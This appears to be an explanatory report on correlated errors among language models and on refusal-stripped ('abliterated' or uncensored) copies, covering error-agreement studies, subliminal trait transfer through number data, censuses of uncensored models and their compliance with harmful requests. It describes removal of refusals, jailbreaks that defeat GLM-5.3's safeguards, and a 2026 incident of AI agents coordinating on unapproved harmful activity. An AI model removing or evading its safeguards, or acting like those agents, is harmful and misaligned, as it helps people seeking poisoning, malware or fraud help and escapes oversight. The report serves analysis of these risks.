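Filling a gap in a model's knowledge takes a lot of training, so most copies keep nearly all of their parent's knowledge and presumably most of its errors. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because the check only helps if the checker makes different mistakes.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

On a multiple-choice test, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, because there are several wrong options. Error agreement is how often they pick the same one:

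E = P( same answer | both wrong )

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 open-weight models to 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average pair agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with the 12.7 percent expected if models chose wrong answers at random. All 60,726 pairs agreed more often than chance.

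A separate set of 71 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Two Llama models agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Meta built one of them, which handles images as well as text, on a language model closely related to the other.

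Kim and colleagues also estimated that, among the 349 models, error agreement was 0.076 higher for two models with the same architecture and 0.066 higher for two from the same company, with size and accuracy held equal. The architecture figure probably understates the effect of a common parent, because the researchers sorted models by the type of code that runs them. The Llama type includes models that other companies trained from scratch, such as Falcon3 and Yi.

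In the set of 71 models, error agreement was also about 0.14 higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 0.02 higher when they came from the same company. Picking the best models from two rival companies may therefore give less variety than picking two mediocre models from one company.

Some of the shared mistakes may come from the tests. Good models will choose a wrong option that is nearly right more often than bad models will. If the answer key is mistaken, the good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

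### The missing figure for parents and copies

There seems to be no published figure for error agreement between a parent and its refusal-stripped copy. The 349 models include about two dozen abliterated or uncensored copies, several of them alongside their parents, but Kim and colleagues don't report those pairs separately. They do list each model's accuracy:

| Parent | Parent's accuracy | Abliterated copy's accuracy |
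| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 52% | 45% |
| Mistral Small, 22 billion | 41% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 38% | 39% |

The Llama copy must have got at least about 800 questions wrong that its parent got right, so removing refusals can change many ordinary answers. The other three pairs could be almost identical, but the scores don't prove it. The Qwen2.5 parent was wrong on 57 percent of the questions and its copy on 58 percent, so both were wrong on somewhere between 15 and 57 percent. On those shared errors, they could have chosen the same wrong option every time or never. The list also leaves out badly damaged copies, because Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on a public leaderboard. They published their data, so it should be easy to work out how often each pair missed the same questions and chose the same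 wrong option.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned foundation models for different tasks and measured whether the average scores of models from the same foundation model rose and fell together. This measurement can show whether models built on a weak foundation model tend to be weak too, but not whether two of them give the same wrong answer.

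Error agreement between parent and copy is probably high in most cases, perhaps close to that of the two Llama models. A refusal edit adds no knowledge, so it can't correct facts that the parent had wrong. But it can add new mistakes, as the copies' lower scores on questions about popular misconceptions suggest. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore reveal some of the copy's new mistakes but hardly any of the inherited ones.

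### Better models, more similar mistakes

If copies of one parent share its mistakes, using models with different parents can help. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this helps less as models improve.

Raw agreement exaggerates how similar good models are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by luck alone. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

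κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models would. The measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if their first choices differ.

The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers. More accurate models had a higher average κ. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models that had been through post-training. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes most cases in which one model is a modified copy of another, but not every family connection, because developers also train models on each other's output, as Bespoke Labs did with R1.

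Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges favored models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion weights marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41 percent versus 51). A parent would therefore be a poor judge of its copy's facts, since it would tend to accept the errors they share.

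Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on weaker models' answers. The stronger models gained more when their mistakes had differed from the weaker models' mistakes before training. This is only a correlation. Testing whether the difference caused the gain would require making a model err differently without making it less capable, which they call an open problem. No one has shown that removing refusals does this.

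### How models write and how they fail

Measuring how often models make the same mistakes requires a test with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared mistakes from ordinary writing instead. They had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then used file compression to measure how differently the models wrote.

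A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns it has already met. If two answers have a lot in common, the program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs alone. Let C(x) be the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) that of the two answers joined together. Then

distance(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)} ) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose one answer compresses to 1,000 bytes, the other to 800, and both together to 1,300. The distance is (1,300 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.5. Two identical answers would have a distance close to 0.

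The length of the answers and the characters they use also affect this number. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the characters in every answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones could predict. The remainder depended on the order of the characters. They compared it with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks.

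Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The average correlation was −0.216, with accuracy and differences in meaning held fixed. This is weak, accounting for less than 5 percent of the variation in rank among pairs. It weakened further, to −0.128 and −0.106, when the researchers used better models to measure differences in meaning. Removing each model's general tendencies first gave stronger correlations, between −0.25 and −0.34, which did not weaken when the better models were used.

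Tieman and Markou then formed teams of five models that answer by majority vote. They picked the 200 most varied teams, by their measure, from the 501,942 possible among 38 models. Those teams gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for equally capable teams. When teams needed four matching votes to answer, the varied teams answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered.

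The gain is small, partly because there was little variety to choose from. The 38 models came from 20 providers, but their answers to the open-ended prompts were similar in meaning. A refusal-stripped copy would probably add little by this measure, since its parent would also have answered these ordinary prompts.

### Two kinds of diversity

Tieman and Markou borrow a distinction from ecology. Functional diversity is variety in the jobs that a system's members do. Response diversity is variety in how members that do the same job react when something goes wrong, and only this kind provides a backup. A meadow with bees and earthworms has functional diversity, because bees pollinate and earthworms turn the soil. If it also has several kinds of pollinator, some of which stay active in a cold spring, it has response diversity too, and its flowers will still have pollinators when spring is cold.

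A refusal-stripped copy mostly adds functional diversity, which means it does work that its parent declines, such as summarizing a violent crime for a court. When both models answer a question about a drug interaction, they do the same job, and the copy is a useful backup only if it is right when its parent is wrong. That is unlikely because the copy inherits its parent's facts and leanings. For example, copies that had stopped refusing still had their parent's slant on Taiwan.

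Parent and copy do respond differently to one disturbance, which is wording that triggers a mistaken refusal. In the software repair tests, the Gemma parent lost many of its usable answers to such wording, while its copy was hardly affected. Someone repairing software could therefore use the copy as a backup when the parent refuses, but it would not protect them against bad patches.

The two kinds of diversity can also fail together. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few refused. A more varied group might have included more agents that refused, although the willing ones could perhaps have carried on without them.

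### Traits passed on through numbers

Models with a common ancestor can also pass traits to each other through training data that doesn't mention those traits. In a 2025 study of what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student picked up the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this worked as long as both models came from the same base model.

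A simplified version of the mathematics shows why a common starting point should help. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and θ + Δ the teacher's weights once it has the preference. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on number prompts differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. The student starts at θ, and one small step of training towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between that change and the teacher's own is

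Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so training moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at least not away from it, even though the training data is only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so we can't use this argument to predict which way it will move.

That doesn't mean the trait can't pass between unrelated models, and later work shows that it can. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small Pythia models, whose developers had trained several versions from different starting weights or on the same data in a different order. They compared each student with control students that had learned from numbers by a teacher without the preference:

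| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is in the probability that the student names the teacher's favorite animal. Unrelated models also pass on the preference, but much more weakly, and the median excludes the many runs with no clear effect. In a second model family, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 when they had different starting weights and data.

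Part of the explanation is how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies for the Pythia teachers, then made up new sequences with the same frequencies and no other pattern. These sequences still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference between copies of one model. In OLMo they passed on only 5 to 36 percent.

Related teachers lost their advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher had more effect than one made from the student's own base model. Developers often use this method to train small models from large ones. The experiments used mostly small models and preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colors, so they don't show whether a missing refusal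 would spread in the same way. They do show that training on another model's output may pass on traits that aren't apparent in the text, and that models with different parents can come to share a trait.

### Recognizing a copy

Publishers of derivatives don't always name the parent correctly, or at all, but the relationship is usually easy to check with both sets of weights. In the Qwen pair, for example, most of the blocks of weights that Ko checked were identical in parent and copy. Separately trained models would share almost none. Further training can alter every weight slightly, but the copy's weights will normally stay far closer to its parent's than to any other model's.

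The difference between the weights can even show what the copy has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify a trait from the changes that training made to a student's weights, without seeing the training data. The method uses directions for particular words, calculated from the base model.

Without the weights, a tester has to rely on what the models write. Kim and colleagues found by accident that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong (99.87 percent). The researchers know of no public statement that the two are related. Agreement this close is hard to explain without some connection, but it doesn't show what the connection is.

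In 2024, Yax and colleagues introduced PhyloLM, a method for inferring models' descent from their outputs. It adapts a method from genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's response as the variant of that gene. Models with similar variants count as close relatives.

Tieman and Markou ran PhyloLM on 30 of their models and found almost no correlation (+0.017) between its distances and shared wrong answers. PhyloLM probably worked badly on these models. It suits models that simply continue a text, but these were chat models, and the first four characters of a chat reply are often just a conventional opening. Its distances also changed considerably when Tieman and Markou changed the prompts. A less likely explanation is that kinship matters less for mistakes than the two Llama models suggest.

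Refusals would be a poor way to tell which models are related. A tester who compared only answers to harmful requests would group an abliterated Llama with every other model that complies, and its parent with every other model that refuses. The tester would be more likely to group the two together by comparing their answers to arithmetic questions.

### Three checkers and one willing model

Suppose a hospital has three models check every prescription, and each model misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss

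0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. If the models are identical, all three miss 10 percent, and the hospital has paid for two useless checks.

Real models fall somewhere between making identical mistakes and making independent ones. Suppose each of three models misses 10 percent of cases, half because of a flaw all three share and half independently. All three would miss the same case about 5 percent of the time, 50 times the 0.1 percent expected if their mistakes were fully independent. Adding more checkers with the same flaw would barely help, because even a hundred of them would still miss those 5 percent.

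Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, but the models' rankings clearly agreed far more than independent rankings would.

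Refusals work the other way round, because a person who wants help with a poisoning can try one model after another and needs only one to comply. Suppose that each of three models complies with 10 percent of such requests. If they comply with the same ones, the person succeeds 10 percent of the time. If their refusals are independent, the chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or 27.1 percent. Identical models are the worst case for the hospital and the best protection against the poisoner.

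When a refusal-stripped copy is available, the number of other models has little effect on whether someone can get a harmful answer. In the Swiss court study, the Llama parent gave harmful answers to 14.5 percent of the harmful test requests, and its refusal-stripped copy did so for 55.5 percent. Someone with access to both could get a harmful answer to between 55.5 and 70 percent of the requests, depending on how many requests both models answered. Adding ten more models that refuse everything would not lower that range.

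Such a copy is valuable for lawful work for the same reason. The copy refused none of the court's own requests, so a translator with both models could always get a draft. That draft may still contain mistakes that both models make.

When models refuse different harmful requests, a company can block more of those requests by sending each one through several models and letting any of them block it. Three models that each let through 10 percent of harmful requests, independently of one another, would together let through 0.1 percent. They would also block more harmless requests. If each model wrongly blocks 5 percent of those, again independently, the three together would block about 14 percent. This arrangement protects only the company's own service, since a person running a refusal-stripped copy on their own computer can bypass the other models.

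## Refusal-stripped models in circulation

Most people who use a refusal-stripped model can download one that somebody else has made, usually from the largest public website for sharing models. Each model there has its own page and set of files, called a repository. Several groups have tried to count the refusal-stripped ones, and their totals differ by thousands.

### Originals and repackaged copies

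The most detailed census is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched the site with 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and also collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. It then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. About 30 percent were irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original refusal-stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, and 547 merges, which blend the weights of several models.

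A repackaged copy is an original that someone has compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. Originals and repackaged copies mostly come from different people. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61 percent of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52 percent of the copies. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine each, and the remaining originals average fewer than two.

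For judging diversity, 3,471 is the better starting number because it excludes repackaged copies, which are supposed to behave exactly like their originals. Compression sometimes changes a model's behavior unintentionally, as when it made a version of R1 1776 refuse again. Even 3,471 may be too high, because 10a Labs counted repositories without checking whether any held the same weights.

### Why the counts differ

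Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories on the same site, published by 1,303 accounts. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500. The three sources counted different things:

| Source | Period or date | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals | 3,471 |
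| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 9, 2025 | Originals and copies together, found by keyword | 8,608 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models carrying certain tags | More than 6,500 |

Sokhansanj's total looks much larger than 10a Labs' 3,471 mainly because it includes repackaged copies. At least 53.5 percent of his repositories hold files in a format designed for home computers. He also searched for "roleplay", a word publishers use for models trained to play characters, some of which may refuse as often as their parents do. He used fixed rules to filter out image generators and other unsuitable kinds of model, but no person or model judged whether each remaining repository was refusal-stripped. If 30 percent of his results were irrelevant, as in 10a Labs' search, about 6,000 would be left.

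The July 2026 figure is the latest and lowest of the three totals, but this doesn't mean that the number of models is falling. A count by tag misses every model whose publisher didn't use the tag. It also covers only models on the site at the time, while 10a Labs counted models as it collected them, including some that have since disappeared. One account with 936 repackaged copies disappeared after the data was collected.

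10a Labs also cites a study that identified about 11,000 uncensored models using a program trained on a small set of examples. Nobody knows which total is most accurate. 10a Labs did not estimate how many models its search had missed, look at other sites, or have people check GPT-5's sorting. On any of these counts, refusal-stripped models are a tiny share of published models. The site held more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj finished collecting, so his 8,608 were about 0.4 percent of the total.

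### The effect of automation

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then someone published a program that automates abliteration. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new refusal-stripped originals a month in the 22 months before the program came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. More than two fifths of all the originals in the census date from those four and a half months.

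The program accounts for much of the rise. None of the originals published in October 2025 came from it, but 132 of November's did, and in early 2026 it produced 54 percent of new originals. It also brought in new people, and the number of accounts that had ever published an original grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Accounts using the program published an average of 4.6 models, compared with 2.1 for those that fine-tuned models on examples without refusals.

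If the labels are right, the program can't explain the whole increase. It would account for 54 percent of the 338 models a month, or about 183. The remaining 155 or so would still be well above the earlier 89. But the labels are incomplete. Across the whole census, 21 percent of originals give no sign of how their makers removed the refusals, and another 17 percent mention abliteration without naming a program. Some of these may have come from the same program, so its real share could be higher.

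Automated abliteration has produced many models that vary little, because the method adds no training text and the makers all aim to remove refusals. The models differ mainly in which parent they came from and in the side effects of abliteration.

### A few families of parents

Most of the modified models in 10a Labs' data also descend from four companies' models. Western models are the parents of 57 percent and Chinese models of 38 percent. Meta's Llama accounts for 52 percent of the Western group, Google's Gemma for 17 percent and Mistral for 15 percent. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80 percent of the Chinese group. Multiplying these shares gives about 30 percent of the total each for Llama and Qwen, 10 percent for Gemma and 9 percent for Mistral, or nearly four fifths combined.

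Economists often measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, apply this measure to downloads of open models. Its inverse can be read as an effective number of competitors:

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of family i. With the four shares above, the sum is about 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.008, or roughly 0.2, and the many small families add very little to it. N is therefore about 5, which means that these models are about as concentrated as if five families had equal shares.

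Sokhansanj's data look even more concentrated, with 4,386 of the 8,608 repositories, or 51 percent, based on Llama. This is partly because Qwen became more popular later. He also identified families partly by the type of code that runs a model, so he may have counted other companies' models as Llama, as happened in Kim and colleagues' data.

A single family can contain many parents, however. Llama alone includes several generations of models, ranging from about 1 billion weights to hundreds of billions, and Meta trained many of them separately. People also remove refusals from lesser-known models. One account used the automated program on models from 72 different families, as 10a Labs classifies them, in 79 days. The models in the data are clearly concentrated by company, but they could still come from hundreds of distinct parents.

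The mix of families also changes quickly. Chinese models made up 1 percent of new entries in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and their quarterly share has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, since Qwen had become one of the most widely used open families. The people who strip refusals seem to work on whatever good models developers release, so most of the variety in knowledge and skill among their copies comes from those developers.

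### Copies that resemble each other

Refusal-stripped models may therefore amount to one change that people have repeatedly made to a limited set of parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found something similar for derivatives in general, using family trees reconstructed from 1.86 million models on the site. One tree starts with an IBM model and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model's direct descendants are 13 compressed versions and five fine-tuned ones, and only two of the fine-tuned ones have descendants of their own.

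Laufer and colleagues compared the labels attached to each model, such as its license, languages and task. Models in the same family tree had more similar labels than models picked at random. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also had labels more similar to each other's than to the parent's.

Random changes would have the opposite effect. Suppose that each copy keeps 90 percent of its parent's traits and replaces the rest at random with something new. A copy then shares 90 percent of its traits with its parent but only about

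0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81 percent with a sibling. If all the copies replace the same 10 percent in the same way, they still share 90 percent with the parent, but they share everything with each other. The real trees are closer to the second case. When a copy's license differed from its parent's, for example, the change was usually towards fewer restrictions, and the listed languages tended to narrow to English.

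These findings are about labels, and models with identical labels can behave very differently. Siblings may also resemble each other partly because fine-tuning software fills in labels and descriptions automatically. About 30 percent of derivatives have a description marked as automatically generated.

The Swiss court study is the one case where the same pattern can be checked in refusal behavior. The rate of harmful answers was 14.5 percent for the parent, 55.5 percent for the researchers' own refusal-stripped copy and 82.5 percent for a second copy made by someone else. The parent and the second copy must therefore differ on at least 68 percent of the requests (82.5 − 14.5). The two copies can differ on at most 62 percent (44.5 + 17.5), and only if every request got a harmful answer from at least one copy. So the second copy behaves more like the other copy than like the parent. On these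 requests, the first refusal-stripped copy of a parent adds a new kind of response, and later copies mostly repeat it, though they fail to give it on different requests.

### What published copies do with unsafe requests

Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways around regulations. The modified models complied with 74.1 percent of the requests on average, compared with 18.8 percent for the unmodified ones.

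The gap is large, but the models in the two groups were not matched in pairs. One unmodified model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on output from R1, complied with 41 percent of the requests. The other four averaged about 13 percent. Sokhansanj also counted vague answers as compliance, which raises the figures for both groups.

Compliance varied a good deal among the modified models, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Size made no clear difference, and a model with about 14 billion weights came fourth. The most compliant model was a merge that included another of the models in the test. The subject of the request mattered more. Compliance with harmful instructions, such as writing phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75 percent in the modified ones. It rose least for requests that invited biased statements about groups of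 people, because the unmodified models often answered these already and the modified ones still refused many. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may care less about that category.

The 74.1 percent figure can't be applied to all 8,608 repositories, because he did not choose the 20 models at random. He favored large and recent models and took the leading candidate from each family.

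### Very large parents and permissive ones

Most refusal-stripped models are small. In 10a Labs' census, 41 percent have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that a good home computer can run. Removing refusals from the largest open models is less predictable and often makes them worse at other things, but researchers have done it with Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one of Anthropic's tests once its safety restrictions were removed. The publisher of another edited copy of GLM-5.3 claims that the copy refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Neither figure measures how well the altered models do ordinary work.

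If the edit damages the strongest parents, the most capable refusal-stripped models will be weaker than the models they came from. Few people own hardware that can run a model with a trillion weights, but a company that does could offer such a model online to anyone with an account.

Some developers release models that refuse little to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Zhipu AI, on offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be used for good or harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it.

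GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well they resist jailbreak prompts, and added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can circumvent its safeguards anyway. The safeguards of the newer GLM-5.3 also seem weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but SaferAI independently found a similar contrast.

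If a parent model never refuses hacking requests, a copy with its refusals removed will respond to them in much the same way, and the pair is not evidence that models from one parent can differ. The contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 also shows that separately trained models can respond in opposite ways without anyone modifying them, so someone looking for a model that complies may not need a modified copy. Still, people have published refusal-stripped copies of GLM-5.3, evidently because they thought it had refusals worth removing.

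### Downloads and use

Longpre and colleagues, who had access to the site's full download records for June 2020 to August 2025, found that more than half of its 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Together, those models accounted for only 2.4 percent of downloads. If refusal-stripped models follow the same pattern, much of the recent increase may consist of models that hardly anyone has tried.

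Sokhansanj's figures suggest that use is concentrated. The repositories he found had 43.1 million downloads, not counting the 9.7 percent of them for which he had no figure. Twenty accounts received 85.8 percent of those downloads. For comparison, one popular unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion weights had 38.4 million downloads.

Download counts, however, are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who rents a fresh computer for each session may download the same model every time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Longpre and colleagues also found that many downloads of old models come from programs that fetch them for routine tests and never really use them. To reduce such errors, they counted one download per user per day and, for many analyses, only downloads within a year of a model's release. Sokhansanj had only the public totals,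 so he couldn't make these corrections.

Longpre and colleagues also had to decide whether to credit a derivative's downloads to the derivative or to the model it came from. They consider both choices valid, and in some analyses they credit the original developer. That method counts every download of an abliterated Llama as a download of Llama, so refusal-stripped models add nothing to the measured variety. The other method counts each altered copy as a separate model. Download records can't settle which method is right, because that depends on whether the difference in behavior matters.

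Repackaged copies are especially hard to assess. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up 47.5 percent of the repositories but received only 10.1 percent of the downloads, and he concludes that most of them see little use. 10a Labs thinks they matter a great deal because they make a model easy to run. Both could be right about what they measured, since Sokhansanj's figures don't include downloads from a separate service that distributes ready-to-run models. Among the applications that 10a Labs studied, 43 percent mention that service, and only 14 percent mention downloading directly from the main site.

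Programs built on these models are closer to actual use. 10a Labs searched a public code-sharing site and found 1,643 programs that use a refusal-stripped model, recommend one or have one as their default. Chatbots made up 37 percent, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. One family of refusal-stripped models accounted for 30 percent of the programs, mainly because it was easy to install. The number of new programs a month began to rise in mid-2025, before automated refusal removal increased the supply of models, so convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

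10a Labs classed 411 of the programs, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. This category covers programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware and, more broadly, those producing content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". 10a Labs classed the other 75 percent as ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes, and none as harmless. A tool like the Swiss court's would presumably have been classed as ambiguous too. As with the models, no person checked the sorting.

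The company whose website hosts the models has trouble making the same distinction. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. The developer of one removal program told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". In October 2026 the company took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had advertised it for cyberattacks, but it left similar ones up and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

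Published code doesn't show whether anyone runs it or what users ask it. All these counts would also miss programs that are never published. People planning a crime have good reason to keep theirs private, and a court or hospital that alters a model on its own computers may never upload the result.
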